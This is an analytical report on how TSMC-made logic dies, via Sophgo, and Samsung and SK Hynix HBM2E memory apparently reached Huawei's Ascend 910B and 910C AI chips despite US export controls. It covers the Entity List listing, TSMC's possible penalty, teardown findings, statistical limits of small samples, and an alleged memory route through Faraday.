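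The Sophgo link also makes old stock an unlikely explanation. TSMC was still shipping to Sophgo in October 2024, and a letter of 6 August 2026 from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, dates the diversion to 2023 and 2024 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The letter relies on estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, not on TSMC's order records.

Before the link became public, commentators doubted that such a scheme could work. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it impossible for an intermediary to pass off such a complex Huawei processor as its own. heise online thought TSMC would have recognised the chip unless Huawei had changed it extensively from the original 910. The size of the 910B die and the smaller number of cores that Tom's Hardware noted in die photographs suggest that Huawei had done this,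 so TSMC engineers would have seen a very large AI processor that the company had not made before.

### The Entity List decision

The United States restricted Sophgo less than three months after TSMC stopped shipping to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), effective 16 January, added 14 companies in China and two in Singapore. Most have names that include Sophgo or a related Chinese name, and one is Xiamen Sophgo, the company whose denial Clarke reported. The bureau accused the companies of supporting advanced chips that further Chinese weapons and surveillance programmes and of supplying Chinese public security users. It also said they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei".

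This is weaker than a finding that Sophgo had sent chips to Huawei. An interagency committee can list a company by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The published notice does not mention TSMC, the 910B or any particular order.

Politicians have made stronger claims. Moolenaar called Sophgo a Huawei "front company" in the August 2026 letter, and Elizabeth Warren, ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in July 2026 of an "intermediary shell entity". The bureau's notice describes Sophgo as supplying other customers, so it was evidently more than an empty shell. It could still have acted as a front for particular orders, but the notice does not establish that it did.

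The listing required suppliers to get a licence, with a presumption of denial, before supplying Sophgo, including with foreign-made chips. TSMC had already stopped deliveries, so the listing's main effect on this supply route was to keep Sophgo from moving its orders to another foundry.

### TSMC's legal exposure

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into TSMC's work for Sophgo, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story from 8 April. TSMC said it was cooperating and repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

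Even if that statement is true of direct sales, TSMC could still be liable, because the Huawei restriction also covers sales through other firms if the seller has reason to know the chips are going to Huawei. TSMC also needed a licence to make certain advanced chips for any Chinese customer. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argued that TSMC should not have made this chip for a Chinese company because it was designed for AI. On that argument, the chip's performance matters more than what TSMC knew about Huawei.

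A foundry often depends on its customer for information about a chip's performance. Moolenaar wrote that before 2025 Chinese companies could "simply lie" to chipmakers about a chip's specifications and final user. If Sophgo did this, the dispute would be over whether TSMC should have noticed. TSMC had the chip's full layout, including its size and arrangement of computing cores, so it had more information than a distributor handling sealed components would.

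The $1 billion figure comes from the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions. In his letter, Moolenaar cites SemiAnalysis to value Sophgo's wafers at roughly $500 million, which doubles to about $1 billion. The two figures may not be independent, because SemiAnalysis published its estimate eight days after the Reuters story.

Settlements can be much smaller than the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, or about 27 percent. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) reported that the German company agreed in 2026 to pay half the value of its sales. The same percentages of $500 million would be about $136 million and $250 million. These cases are only a rough guide because Seagate and Bosch sold to Huawei, while TSMC's customer on paper was Sophgo.

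Moolenaar called the penalty against TSMC "potential" in August 2026, though some earlier accounts treat it as settled. Notebookcheck wrote in 2025 that TSMC "got fined $1 billion". In December 2025 Moolenaar, writing for the House Select Committee on China (2025), praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, citing only an April Reuters story about a possible fine. Reuters said in that story that the department had taken no public action. The usual first step is a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

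The case changed how TSMC could deal with other Chinese customers. In November 2024 the department ordered it to stop shipments to China of AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced technology. The rule on extra checks by foundries followed in January 2025. Alan Estevez, then in charge of export controls, said the government was making foundries responsible for checking that their chips did not reach restricted companies.

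Warren and Moolenaar later questioned whether that rule still had full legal force. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the separate AI Diffusion Rule, which the department said in May 2025 it would no longer enforce. They were concerned that a foundry might sell advanced dies to an unvetted designer outside China, which could then pass them to a company like Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would still break the rules. Moolenaar wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout.

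A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China identified another gap that let Chinese designers without US approval order some advanced chips if they kept the number of transistors below 30 billion, or left out high-bandwidth memory and stayed within other transistor limits. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says that under the November 2026 regulation, foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge a chip's performance. Sophgo could have falsified such specifications.

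### The 910C and TSMC's reply

TechInsights said in a statement to Bloomberg in October 2025 that TSMC had made the dies in multiple samples of the 910C. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei builds each 910C from two 910B dies. Huawei had begun shipping the 910C in volume earlier that year, after TSMC stopped making the dies.

TSMC replied that the hardware appeared to contain the die "analyzed by this organization in October of 2024", not a more recent die or more advanced technology. It said it had halted production and shipments of that chip since then. This is the closest TSMC has come to publicly confirming the 2024 finding. The reply also implies that production continued until about October 2024, long after Huawei lost access to the foundry. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's claim that it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rule change, unless Huawei excluded chips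 ordered by another company. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the 910C, which were sent during a public holiday.

Dies made from the same masks look alike whatever their age, so the match alone does not prove when TSMC made them. TechInsights could confirm from its images that the dies in the two chips share a design, but the claim that none of the dies is newer depends on TSMC's production records. TSMC said only that the dies "appear" to match, and did not say whether it had seen TechInsights' images.

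TSMC probably stopped production. It was under investigation, and continuing would have been a large risk. The November 2024 order covered chips of this kind, and any delivery to Sophgo after January 2025 would have needed a licence. A new intermediary might have tried to order the same chip, but by then TSMC knew the design and could have checked for it.

According to TSMC, the dies in TechInsights' samples have the old layout. This is consistent with Huawei using up dies it obtained before the halt, which outside estimates put at two to three million in total. A new layout would have suggested a supply route that remained open after the Sophgo case, because Huawei would have had a better chance of obtaining more dies from TSMC with an altered design.

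If TSMC's account is correct, the dies in the 910C were made no later than October 2024. Most were less than two years old when the chip entered mass shipment, going by Moolenaar's dates for the Sophgo diversion. They were much newer than the 2020 laptop processor, and no exemption for goods already in production could have covered them.

### Ascend dies from SMIC

TSMC made some Ascend dies, but SMIC may also have made some. Epoch AI writes that "many" of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, so others may have come from elsewhere. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, includes dies from both foundries in Ascend output. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Huawei was trying to increase the number of 910C chips made by Chinese partners.

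If Sophgo's orders began in 2023, the 910Bs that CSET noted in servers as early as 2022 must have contained dies from another source. SMIC is the obvious candidate, although the dies could also have come from an earlier order placed with TSMC through another company.

The public evidence for SMIC is less direct than the evidence for TSMC, and consists mainly of trade reporting and production estimates. Some of the reporting is inconsistent. The October 2024 Tom's Hardware article describes earlier reports that SMIC made the 910B with its second-generation 7-nanometre process, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* attributes the 910B to SMIC's first-generation process and the 910C to the second.

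That later article also argues that neither chip has any connection to TSMC, and that the dies TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 were for the original 910. TechInsights' 2025 finding contradicts this. The article says the 910C has a single compute die, but Huawei's engineers describe two.

A product name such as "910B" tells a buyer what a chip does but not which foundry made it. Engineers first describe a processor's logic in a form that does not depend on the foundry. They then turn it into a physical layout using the foundry's own design rules and standard circuit blocks. Huawei could therefore have two layouts of the same processor, one for TSMC and one for SMIC. The dies might differ in size, power use and how many pass testing, but software written for one would run on the other. If Huawei set the same speed and number of working cores for both, customers could not easily tell them apart.

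A few samples provide limited evidence about the whole product line. If only half of all 910Cs contained TSMC dies, two randomly chosen chips would still both contain them a quarter of the time. TechInsights has not published the number of samples, so its results show that Huawei used TSMC dies in the 910C, but not in what proportion of the chips.

The proportion of TSMC dies probably fell over time. SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to supply 910C production through the end of 2025. TechInsights had its first 910C by August of that year, when TSMC dies would still have been plentiful. A chip assembled in late 2026 is more likely to contain SMIC dies.

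How much SMIC can make is disputed. In his December 2025 letter, Moolenaar cited a Bloomberg report that the White House had considered estimates of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, but he doubted that China could make the chip at scale, or perhaps at all, without TSMC. His committee's 2026 report cites a US estimate of no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips from Huawei in 2025. Neither forecast shows how many finished chips contain SMIC dies, because Huawei can also use dies it has in storage.

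Huawei's next design, the Ascend 950, appears to suit SMIC better. According to Epoch AI, it has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for those in the 910C, probably because smaller dies give a better yield (the share that work). If fatal defects are scattered at random and average one per 665 square millimetres, about 37 percent of the larger dies will have none, compared with about 55 percent of the smaller ones. Because the dies differ in size, Huawei cannot build a 950 from leftover 910B dies, so a TSMC-made compute die found in a 950 could not have come from the Sophgo stockpile of 910B dies.

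## Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the Ascend packages

Bloomberg reported on 3 October 2025 that TechInsights had found high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. This appears to be the only published laboratory finding on who made the memory in an Ascend chip. It comes from two packages, and the public accounts give no manufacturing date for the memory stacks inside them. No similar finding is public for the 910B or the newer Ascend 950.

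### The two 910C samples

Bloomberg identified the memory as HBM2E, an older generation than the HBM3 and HBM3E in current accelerators. TechInsights told Bloomberg that it had found Samsung and SK Hynix components in two different samples. One package probably held Samsung stacks and the other SK Hynix stacks, but Bloomberg did not say which sample was which, and its wording does not quite rule out a package with both.

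Other news outlets repeated the finding, sometimes less precisely. According to *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025), a short item on the financial site Investing.com, TechInsights found "multiple samples of equipment" from the Asian suppliers, whereas Bloomberg had written of multiple samples of the 910C. The item also reports, as Bloomberg did, that the Korean memory came from two separate samples, but it is based on the Bloomberg article and so adds no independent confirmation.

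The identification itself is probably right, because memory dies usually carry their maker's marks and TechInsights already had a reference part for Samsung. TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* covers the critical dimensions and manufacturing process of an HBM2E die from an Intel server processor, the Xeon Max 9462.

TechInsights has not said publicly whether the 910C contains this Samsung die, but the die's capacity would fit. It holds 16 gigabits, or 2 GB, so a stack of eight holds 16 GB, which is the capacity per stack implied by Huawei's figures for the 910C. With eight such stacks, a 910C would contain 64 memory dies.

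The speed also fits, because each stack in the 910C is faster than the HBM2 in the original 910, but this doesn't indicate who made the memory.

The 910C cont, in different units, memory from two companies, which suggests that Huawei had prepared it to work with both. Bloomberg noted that manufacturers typically make HBM for specific processors, and that Samsung struggled for years to get its HBM approved for Nvidia's chips. Stacks from different companies fit the same contacts, but a chip designer still has to check that each company's memory runs reliably at full speed. Huawei probably had both companies' memory for testing well before it began shipping the 910C in volume in 2025.

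### The age of the memory

"Older-generation" refers to the age of the design, so an individual HBM2E stack may be several years old or almost new. Bloomberg wrote that Samsung and SK Hynix had introduced the hardware years earlier, and that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained it.

TechInsights had finished its initial analyses of the 910C by 25 August 2025, so the HBM stacks in the first sample date from before then. If the second sample arrived later, its stacks could date from as late as September. The stacks could therefore date from the years when a manufacturer could generally sell HBM to an unlisted Chinese company without a licence, or from the first eight months of the China-wide restriction.

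The memory's generation also does not determine whether the December 2024 restriction covers it, because the rule sets a limit on bandwidth density. A stack with the 910C's speed is well above that limit. Patel and colleagues describe the restriction as covering memory "more advanced than HBM2E", which would leave the 910C's stacks outside it. Bloomberg's description, HBM2 and more advanced models, is closer to the rule's effect.

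Date codes or the electronic record in each stack could narrow this down, but neither TechInsights' August notice nor its statement in Bloomberg's article includes such a date.

### The 910B

The published findings on the 910B, which Bloomberg reported in October 2024, concern only the logic die. They cannot show who made the memory, because the choice of foundry does not determine which memory Huawei bought.

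TechInsights later said that its 2024 analysis of the 910B covered the advanced packaging as well as the die. A study of the package would normally include the memory stacks, so the firm probably knows who made them, but it does not name the manufacturer in its public notice.

Huawei builds the 910C from two 910B dies and gives it eight memory stacks, four for each die. Since the die works with Korean HBM2E in the 910C, Huawei could have used the same memory in the 910B. It could also have used another supplier or an earlier generation, and only examining the 910B's own stacks would show which.

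No laboratory has publicly identified the maker of the memory in Huawei's Ascend 910B. This is a large gap in the evidence, because Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and that most were 910Bs.

In its public description of the original 910, TechInsights also does not name the memory maker and mentions only the processor's HBM2 interfaces. That memory's origin matters less for export controls, because Huawei launched the chip before the United States restricted sales of standard memory to the company.

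### Other examinations and later chips

The only other readily available close examination of the 910 and 910B is a set of photographs by Kurnalsalts. The photographs show the compute dies, and Tom's Hardware did not name a memory maker when discussing them, so they neither support nor contradict TechInsights' finding on the 910C.

Huawei has said that its newer chips use its own memory. In a speech on 18 September 2025, Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the Ascend 950PR would ship in the first quarter of 2026 with in-house HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. TrendForce lists two types, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the related 950DT.

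The 950PR has 128 GB of this custom memory, according to Epoch AI, the same capacity as the 910C. Tom's Hardware gives a bandwidth of up to 1.6 TB per second for the in-house HBM. If that is the total for a 950PR, the chip has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. The lower bandwidth suggests a different memory arrangement but does not show who made the dies, since Huawei could also run purchased memory below its maximum speed.

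By late 2026 the source of Huawei's "in-house" HBM was still unknown. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source, and that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. "In-house" could therefore mean that Huawei designed the memory dies and had a Chinese factory make them, bought memory dies and stacked them itself, or sold another company's finished stacks under its own name.

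A teardown could help distinguish these possibilities, but no laboratory appears to have published one for a 950-series chip by early December 2026. Analysts would need to examine both the memory dies and the base die beneath them. If Huawei designed only the base die, that die might carry Huawei's marks while the memory above it came from another company. The manufacturer code stored in a custom stack could also be misleading, because whoever builds the stack may be able to choose it. The layout and manufacturing process of the memory dies would be much harder to disguise.

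Huawei will reportedly return to Korean memory for a later chip. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report from the technology publication The Information that Huawei told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory because Chinese companies could not make enough. Huawei also reportedly asked some customers to obtain the memory themselves.

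The Information interviewed smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the supply chain for its account. The Next Web, which published Stan's article, had not verified that account. The report fits Downing's description of the shortage in China, but it concerns Huawei's plans for a future chip. It therefore cannot confirm what TechInsights found in the 910C or show what is in the 950PR.

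### The companies' replies

In the statements Bloomberg published, neither memory maker disputed the identification. SK Hynix said it "ceased all transactions with Huawei after the restrictions were placed in 2020" and was committed to following export regulations. Samsung said it strictly complied with US rules and had no business relationships with "entities outlined in the regulations". Huawei did not reply.

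Samsung and SK Hynix gave The Information similar answers a year later, in 2026. Both said they complied with export rules, according to Stan, and SK Hynix repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

These replies are about customers, while a teardown identifies parts, so it can test only a little of what the companies said. Samsung and SK Hynix could each have made the memory without selling it to Huawei, if another company bought it first. Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold HBM to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. Samsung's reply does not address this, because it covers companies named in the regulations, and a Chinese buyer might not be among them.

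SK Hynix's statement is more specific because it names Huawei and gives a year. The stack's manufacturing date would show whether an old direct sale could explain the finding. If SK Hynix made the stack in the middle of 2020, it could have delivered it to Huawei before the temporary exemption ended that September. If the stack dated from 2022, either SK Hynix had supplied Huawei after all or Huawei had obtained the memory through someone else, and examining the silicon would not determine which.

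| Statement | What a laboratory could check | What other evidence it would take |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions | Whether it made the stack before or after the restrictions | Sales records showing the first buyer |
| Samsung has no business relationships with entities named in the regulations | Whether Samsung made the stack, and when | Samsung's customer records and the buyers' links to listed companies |
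| Both companies comply with export rules | Dates that limit which rules could have applied | Licences, delivery dates and what each seller knew about the buyer |
| Huawei uses in-house HBM in the 950PR | The design and manufacturing process of the memory dies | Contracts with the factory and the packaging company |

TSMC had said that it no longer made the logic die found in the same chips, but Samsung and SK Hynix did not say in their published statements when they last made this type of HBM2E stack. They also did not say whether they had asked TechInsights for serial numbers that might identify the first buyer.

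Without a serial number, a Samsung stack could have gone first to any of Samsung's HBM2E customers, including companies in the supply chain for Intel's Xeon Max.

### What two samples say about the product line

Two packages are enough to show that Huawei used Korean memory in some 910Cs. They say much less about how many. Suppose that a share *p* of all 910Cs contains foreign memory and that a laboratory chooses *n* of them at random. The chance that every one contains foreign memory is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. The 95 percent lower bound is the share at which this chance equals 5 percent:

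*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If two samples both contain foreign memory, the lower bound on the true share is the square root of 0.05, or about 22 percent. If the share were lower, a laboratory would find foreign memory in both samples less than one time in twenty.

| Random samples, all with foreign memory | 95% lower bound on the share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
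| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The bound does not estimate the share of 910Cs that contain foreign memory. A laboratory that tested two would always find foreign memory in both if every 910C contained it, but would also do so 49 percent of the time if only 70 percent did.

The bound depends on the number of samples and hardly at all on the size of the product line. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, and at that volume the 22 percent bound is about 146,000 chips. If Huawei had shipped ten times as many, the same two samples would still give a bound of 22 percent.

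The teardowns provide even less evidence of how Huawei divided its purchases between Samsung and SK Hynix. Suppose that one sample contained only Samsung memory and the other only SK Hynix memory. If Samsung's share of the product line is *q*, the chance of finding its memory at least once in two random samples is 1 − (1 − *q*)². This reaches 5 percent when *q* is about 2.5 percent, which is therefore the lower bound for Samsung's share. The same calculation applies to SK Hynix, so either company could have supplied almost all of the memory.

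The calculation for foreign memory as a whole also assumes that every package opened contained some. Bloomberg described two samples with Korean memory but did not say whether TechInsights had opened others. If the firm had opened five packages and found foreign memory in only two, the lower bound would fall from 22 percent to about 8 percent. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that this happened.

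### Why purchased samples are not random

A laboratory cannot draw a random sample of 910Cs when it has to take what a customer or reseller will part with. Those chips may come disproportionately from early production, one region, or buyers with spare units.

Chips from the same seller may also have come from the same batch. If Huawei fits a whole production batch with memory from one delivery, opening ten 910Cs from that batch would reveal little more about the rest of the product line than opening one. The lower bound would then be close to 5 percent instead of 74 percent.

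The same problem arises inside a package. The eight stacks in one 910C probably came from the same supplier and perhaps the same delivery, so they are not eight independent observations. Putting all 16 stacks from two 910Cs into the formula gives a lower bound of about 83 percent, but this treats each stack as independent. The package is a better unit to count, and the batch may be better still.

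This problem may be less serious for TechInsights' samples. If one contained Samsung memory and the other SK Hynix memory, they probably came from different batches, or at least from a batch that Huawei assembled with memory from both companies. Both could still be early chips, so the finding is weak evidence about chips that Huawei assembled in 2026.

Better evidence suggests that most 910Cs from 2025 contain foreign memory. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, had not shipped much HBM. Huawei therefore had few Chinese stacks to use. This supports a share well above 22 percent, but the analysis of Chinese production behind it could have missed a smaller or secret source.

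The share could change quickly as Chinese production grows. It could also vary between customers if Huawei asks some of them to find their own memory, as The Information reported for the 960DT. A teardown of one customer's chip might be little guide to the memory in another's, even if Huawei assembled both in the same month. To measure the share across a product line, a laboratory would need chips from several customers and production periods, with a record of where it bought each one.

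## When and through whom the memory was bought

Huawei could have bought the Korean memory in the 910C before the United States restricted its purchases in 2020, obtained it through other companies that bought it between then and the end of 2024, or received it after the China-wide restriction on HBM began. Most of the published evidence points to the second of these periods, especially 2024, when Chinese companies were buying Samsung memory because they expected a new rule. This evidence comes from anonymous sources, an analyst firm's estimates and company accounts, and none of it concerns the stacks that TechInsights examined.

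### What a teardown could settle

If *m* is a stack's manufacturing date and *a* is the package's assembly date, the date *t* on which the stack reached the packaging site lies between them:

*m* ≤ *t* ≤ *a*

Huawei began shipping the 910C in volume in 2025, so *a* will usually fall after the HBM restriction began. In those cases, only the stack's own date can rule out any of the possibilities. A stack made in February 2025 must have arrived after the restriction began. An old date rules out much less, because a stack made in early 2020 could have spent five years in a distributor's warehouse before reaching Huawei.

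| Account | What a teardown would show | Record that would confirm it | Was the supply lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei bought the memory before the 2020 restrictions | A stack made by mid-September 2020 | The maker's invoice and delivery record, naming Huawei | Generally yes |
| Other companies bought it before 31 December 2024 | A stack made before that date | The maker's log of serial numbers, then the buyer's own stock and sales records | The first sale generally was, if the seller had no reason to know about Huawei. The transfer to Huawei needed a licence |
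| Loose stacks entered China from 31 December 2024 | A stack of any age | Export declarations and transport records | Only with a licence |
| Stacks entered China after that date inside another package | A stack of any age, perhaps with signs of earlier use | The packaging firm's records and the importer's | The export may have been. The transfer to Huawei needed a licence |

The eight stacks in one 910C could have different dates, in which case the calculation applies to each stack separately.

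### A stack from 2023 in a package from 2025

Suppose a laboratory reads a stack's electronic record and finds week 26 of 2023 (beginning 26 June), while the date code on the package is week 10 of 2025 (beginning 3 March). Huawei cannot have bought this stack before the 2020 restrictions, because it had not yet been made.

The stack could have arrived at any time in a period of about 20 months, of which 18 came before the HBM restriction and two after. This does not make an early arrival 90 percent likely, because companies do not buy at a constant rate, and a rush of orders just before the deadline would change the odds. At least four histories fit the two dates:

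- A Chinese server company buys the stack in August 2023 and resells it to Huawei in 2024. The maker needs no licence unless it has reason to know about Huawei, but the reseller does.
- A Chinese company buys the stack on 20 December 2024, when exporters do not yet have to comply with the HBM provisions, and passes it on to Huawei in January. The legal position is the same as in the first history.
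- A distributor outside China buys the stack in 2023 and ships it to China on its own in February 2025. The distributor needs a licence whoever the customer is.
- A design firm outside China buys the stack in 2024 and has it joined to a weak processor. The finished package goes to China in January 2025, where someone removes the memory and sells it to Huawei. The export may not need a licence, but the sale to Huawei does.

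The maker's shipping log would distinguish these histories better than any examination of the silicon, because it would list the first buyer and the date of sale. Tracing how the stack later entered China would require the distributor's or design firm's records.

In all four histories, the final transfer to Huawei came after August 2020 and needed a licence if the supplier knew who the customer was. A laboratory that read these dates could therefore conclude that Huawei had probably received restricted memory, but it could not tell which company had broken the rules or whether the memory's maker had done anything wrong.

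### Memory from before the 2020 restrictions

Huawei has previously kept foreign parts in stock for years, including the TSMC-made processor in its Qingyun laptop. Old stock would also explain how SK Hynix memory could reach the 910C without a breach by SK Hynix or the use of an intermediary.

Huawei is unlikely to have bought the memory for most 910Cs by September 2020. Patel and colleagues forecast 653,000 chips for 2025, which implies about 5.2 million stacks. Huawei would have had to buy that much HBM2E when the generation was still new, for a chip it would not ship in volume for another five years. Its accelerator at the time used four stacks of the older HBM2.

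Huawei may have made a smaller purchase of early HBM2E to develop and test its next chips, and some of that memory could have ended up in products. It would more likely be in the early 910B than in the 910C, since servers with the 910B appeared in 2022, but no laboratory has published the maker or date of the 910B's memory.

### Buying ahead of the December 2024 rule

The best contemporary account of Chinese purchases is *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters story published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. It reported on 6 August that Huawei, the internet company Baidu and several startups were stockpiling Samsung HBM because they expected American restrictions. Three anonymous sources said the companies had been buying more since early 2024, and one of them said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first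 half of the year.

Chinese demand was mainly for HBM2E, which was then two generations behind the most advanced type. One source said Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chip. TechInsights' finding on the 910C, published about 14 months later, supports the source's account of the memory's maker and generation, though the story did not specify the Ascend model.

The Reuters sources also said Chinese companies turned to Samsung because Micron, the third large HBM maker, had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023 and SK Hynix was concentrating on newer types. Nori Chiou, an investment director in Singapore, told Reuters that American AI companies had already booked the other manufacturers' capacity. Patel and colleagues say Samsung had failed to win a place in Western accelerators and instead sold its HBM to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei.

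This fills a gap in the Reuters story, which lists Huawei among the buyers but does not explain how it bought memory that no supplier could knowingly sell it without a licence. Samsung and SK Hynix declined to comment on the story, and Huawei did not respond. If Samsung sold to unlisted companies without a licence, its defence would be that it had no reason to know the memory was for Huawei.

By August 2024 that defence was harder to make, because a news report had given Samsung public warning that Huawei was using its memory. Although the report did not prove that any particular customer was supplying Huawei, it gave Samsung a reason to ask large Chinese buyers what they were making with the memory. Samsung could have checked the answer more easily if the buyer had its own accelerator than if it was a trading company.

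Other sources broadly agree. CSIS writes that the controls in place before December 2024 allowed Chinese firms to buy "massive volumes of HBM", and that restrictions on particular users and uses had no strategically significant effect. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company*, which summarizes a CSIS study from March 2025, also dates purchases from Samsung and other companies to 2024, before the December controls. CSIS may have relied on the Reuters story for this, so the two may not be independent.

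#### The last month before the deadline

The largest purchases may have come in December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks to China in all, 7 million of them (about 61 percent) in the four weeks between the announcement of the HBM restriction and the compliance deadline of 31 December.

This estimate is uncertain because the same article says that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", which suggests a period longer than a month. Memory stacks also take months to manufacture, so Samsung could have delivered 7 million in four weeks only if most were already in storage or nearly finished. The article explains this by saying that the US government and the press had signalled the restriction for many months. The Reuters story is consistent with this, since it appeared almost four months before the announcement and said that buying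 had already increased.

A rush like this would also mean that a stack's age no longer shows when it was sold. If Samsung sold off its inventory in December 2024, some of the stacks might have been a year or two old, and the mid-2023 stack in the worked example could easily have been one of them.

The December sales were lawful under the new HBM provisions, though an order on Huawei's behalf still needed a licence. The size and timing of an order were not violations in themselves, but an investigator could compare the number of stacks a buyer received with the number of chips it later made. If a company bought 100,000 stacks and used 20,000, its records should show what happened to the other 80,000.

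#### The SK Hynix memory

TechInsights also found SK Hynix components in a 910C, but the evidence above explains the Samsung memory much better. Dawn reported that SK Hynix relied less on the Chinese market, and that its HBM was sold out for 2024 and almost sold out for 2025.

How SK Hynix memory reached Huawei is less certain than how Samsung memory did. It could have come from older production, a distributor, or a customer with more HBM2E than it needed. Patel and colleagues put China's total supply from all makers and shipping methods at 13 million stacks, 1.6 million more than Samsung delivered directly. Some of those 1.6 million may be SK Hynix stacks, but Patel and colleagues do not break the figure down by maker.

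### The allegation about CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL

In April 2025, less than four months after the HBM restriction began, the research firm SemiAnalysis alleged that Samsung memory was still reaching China inside other components. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that CoAsia Electronics, which they called Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. According to the article, Faraday then had the packaging company SPIL join the memory to an inexpensive 16-nanometre logic die and shipped the finished packages to China, where companies could remove the memory and reuse it.

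Patel and colleagues called the shipments "technically allowed" because the December 2024 restriction on HBM does not cover memory in a package whose main function is processing.

That conclusion depends on whether the logic die worked. If it was a working processor, even a weak one, the package could qualify for the exclusion. But in their September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues referred to "non-functional chips with HBM". Processing can hardly be the main function of a package whose processor does not work, so if that description is right, the exporter would have needed a licence. Examining one of the packages could show whether the die worked.

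The exclusion would not have helped a company that knew the memory was for Huawei, because the 2020 restriction also covers packaged chips. The April article says "Chinese companies" could recover the memory, but it does not trace a delivery from Faraday to Huawei.

The passage making the allegation contains no reply from CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL. Samsung's later statements to Bloomberg and The Information do not address sales through a distributor.

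#### Faraday's own publications

Faraday did handle HBM for customers. In October 2024, Faraday Technology announced in the press release *Faraday and Kiwimoore Succeed in 2.5D Packaging Project for Mass Production* that a packaging platform developed with Kiwimoore, which makes networking and interconnect dies, had entered mass production. Kiwimoore's chief executive credited Faraday with ensuring a "stable supply of critical components such as interposers and HBM memory". The release does not mention Huawei, and arranging memory for a customer is an ordinary service for a company like Faraday.

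Faraday's revenue also rose sharply at the right time. Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025) gives revenue of NT$7.4 billion for the first quarter of 2025, 188 percent more than a year earlier. Almost all the growth came from mass production, the business of supplying finished chips. AI and high-performance computing made up 78 percent of mass-production revenue.

Design & Reuse, a trade website, carried the company's results for the third quarter of 2025, by which time most of the increase had disappeared. The reported figures and growth rates give the following series:

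| Quarter | Faraday's mass-production revenue (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 1.6 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2.2 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 6.6 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.8 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.3 |

Revenue tripled in the first quarter after the HBM restriction took full effect, then fell back in two steps. This matches what Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025. They noted that revenue was returning to normal and believed the shipments had stopped because SemiAnalysis had exposed them, privately in late January and publicly later.

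Faraday's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, fell from 42.8 percent to 20.3 percent in a single quarter. Revenue rose by about NT$4.5 billion, but gross profit rose by only about NT$240 million, or roughly 5 percent of the extra revenue. A company that mainly sold its own designs would normally keep much more. The figures suggest that Faraday was reselling expensive components for little more than it paid, and HBM would fit that description.

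A legitimate packaging project would produce the same revenue figures. Faraday had announced mass production for the Kiwimoore project in October 2024, so a large delivery in early 2025 and a fall once the customer had what it needed would have been normal. The earnings summary attributes the growth to mass production and advanced packaging but names no customers. The figures therefore support the claim that Faraday's packaging business grew suddenly, but they do not show where the packages went or what happened to them.

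The accounts also allow a rough upper limit on how much memory could have come by this route. AI and high-performance computing brought in about NT$5.1 billion of mass-production revenue in the first quarter, or about US$156 million at 33 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. If all of it had paid for HBM2E at an assumed US$200 a stack, Faraday could have shipped about 780,000 stacks, enough for 97,000 910Cs. The real number would be lower, because the revenue also paid for logic dies, interposers, packaging and perhaps unrelated projects. At US$100 a stack, the limit would double.

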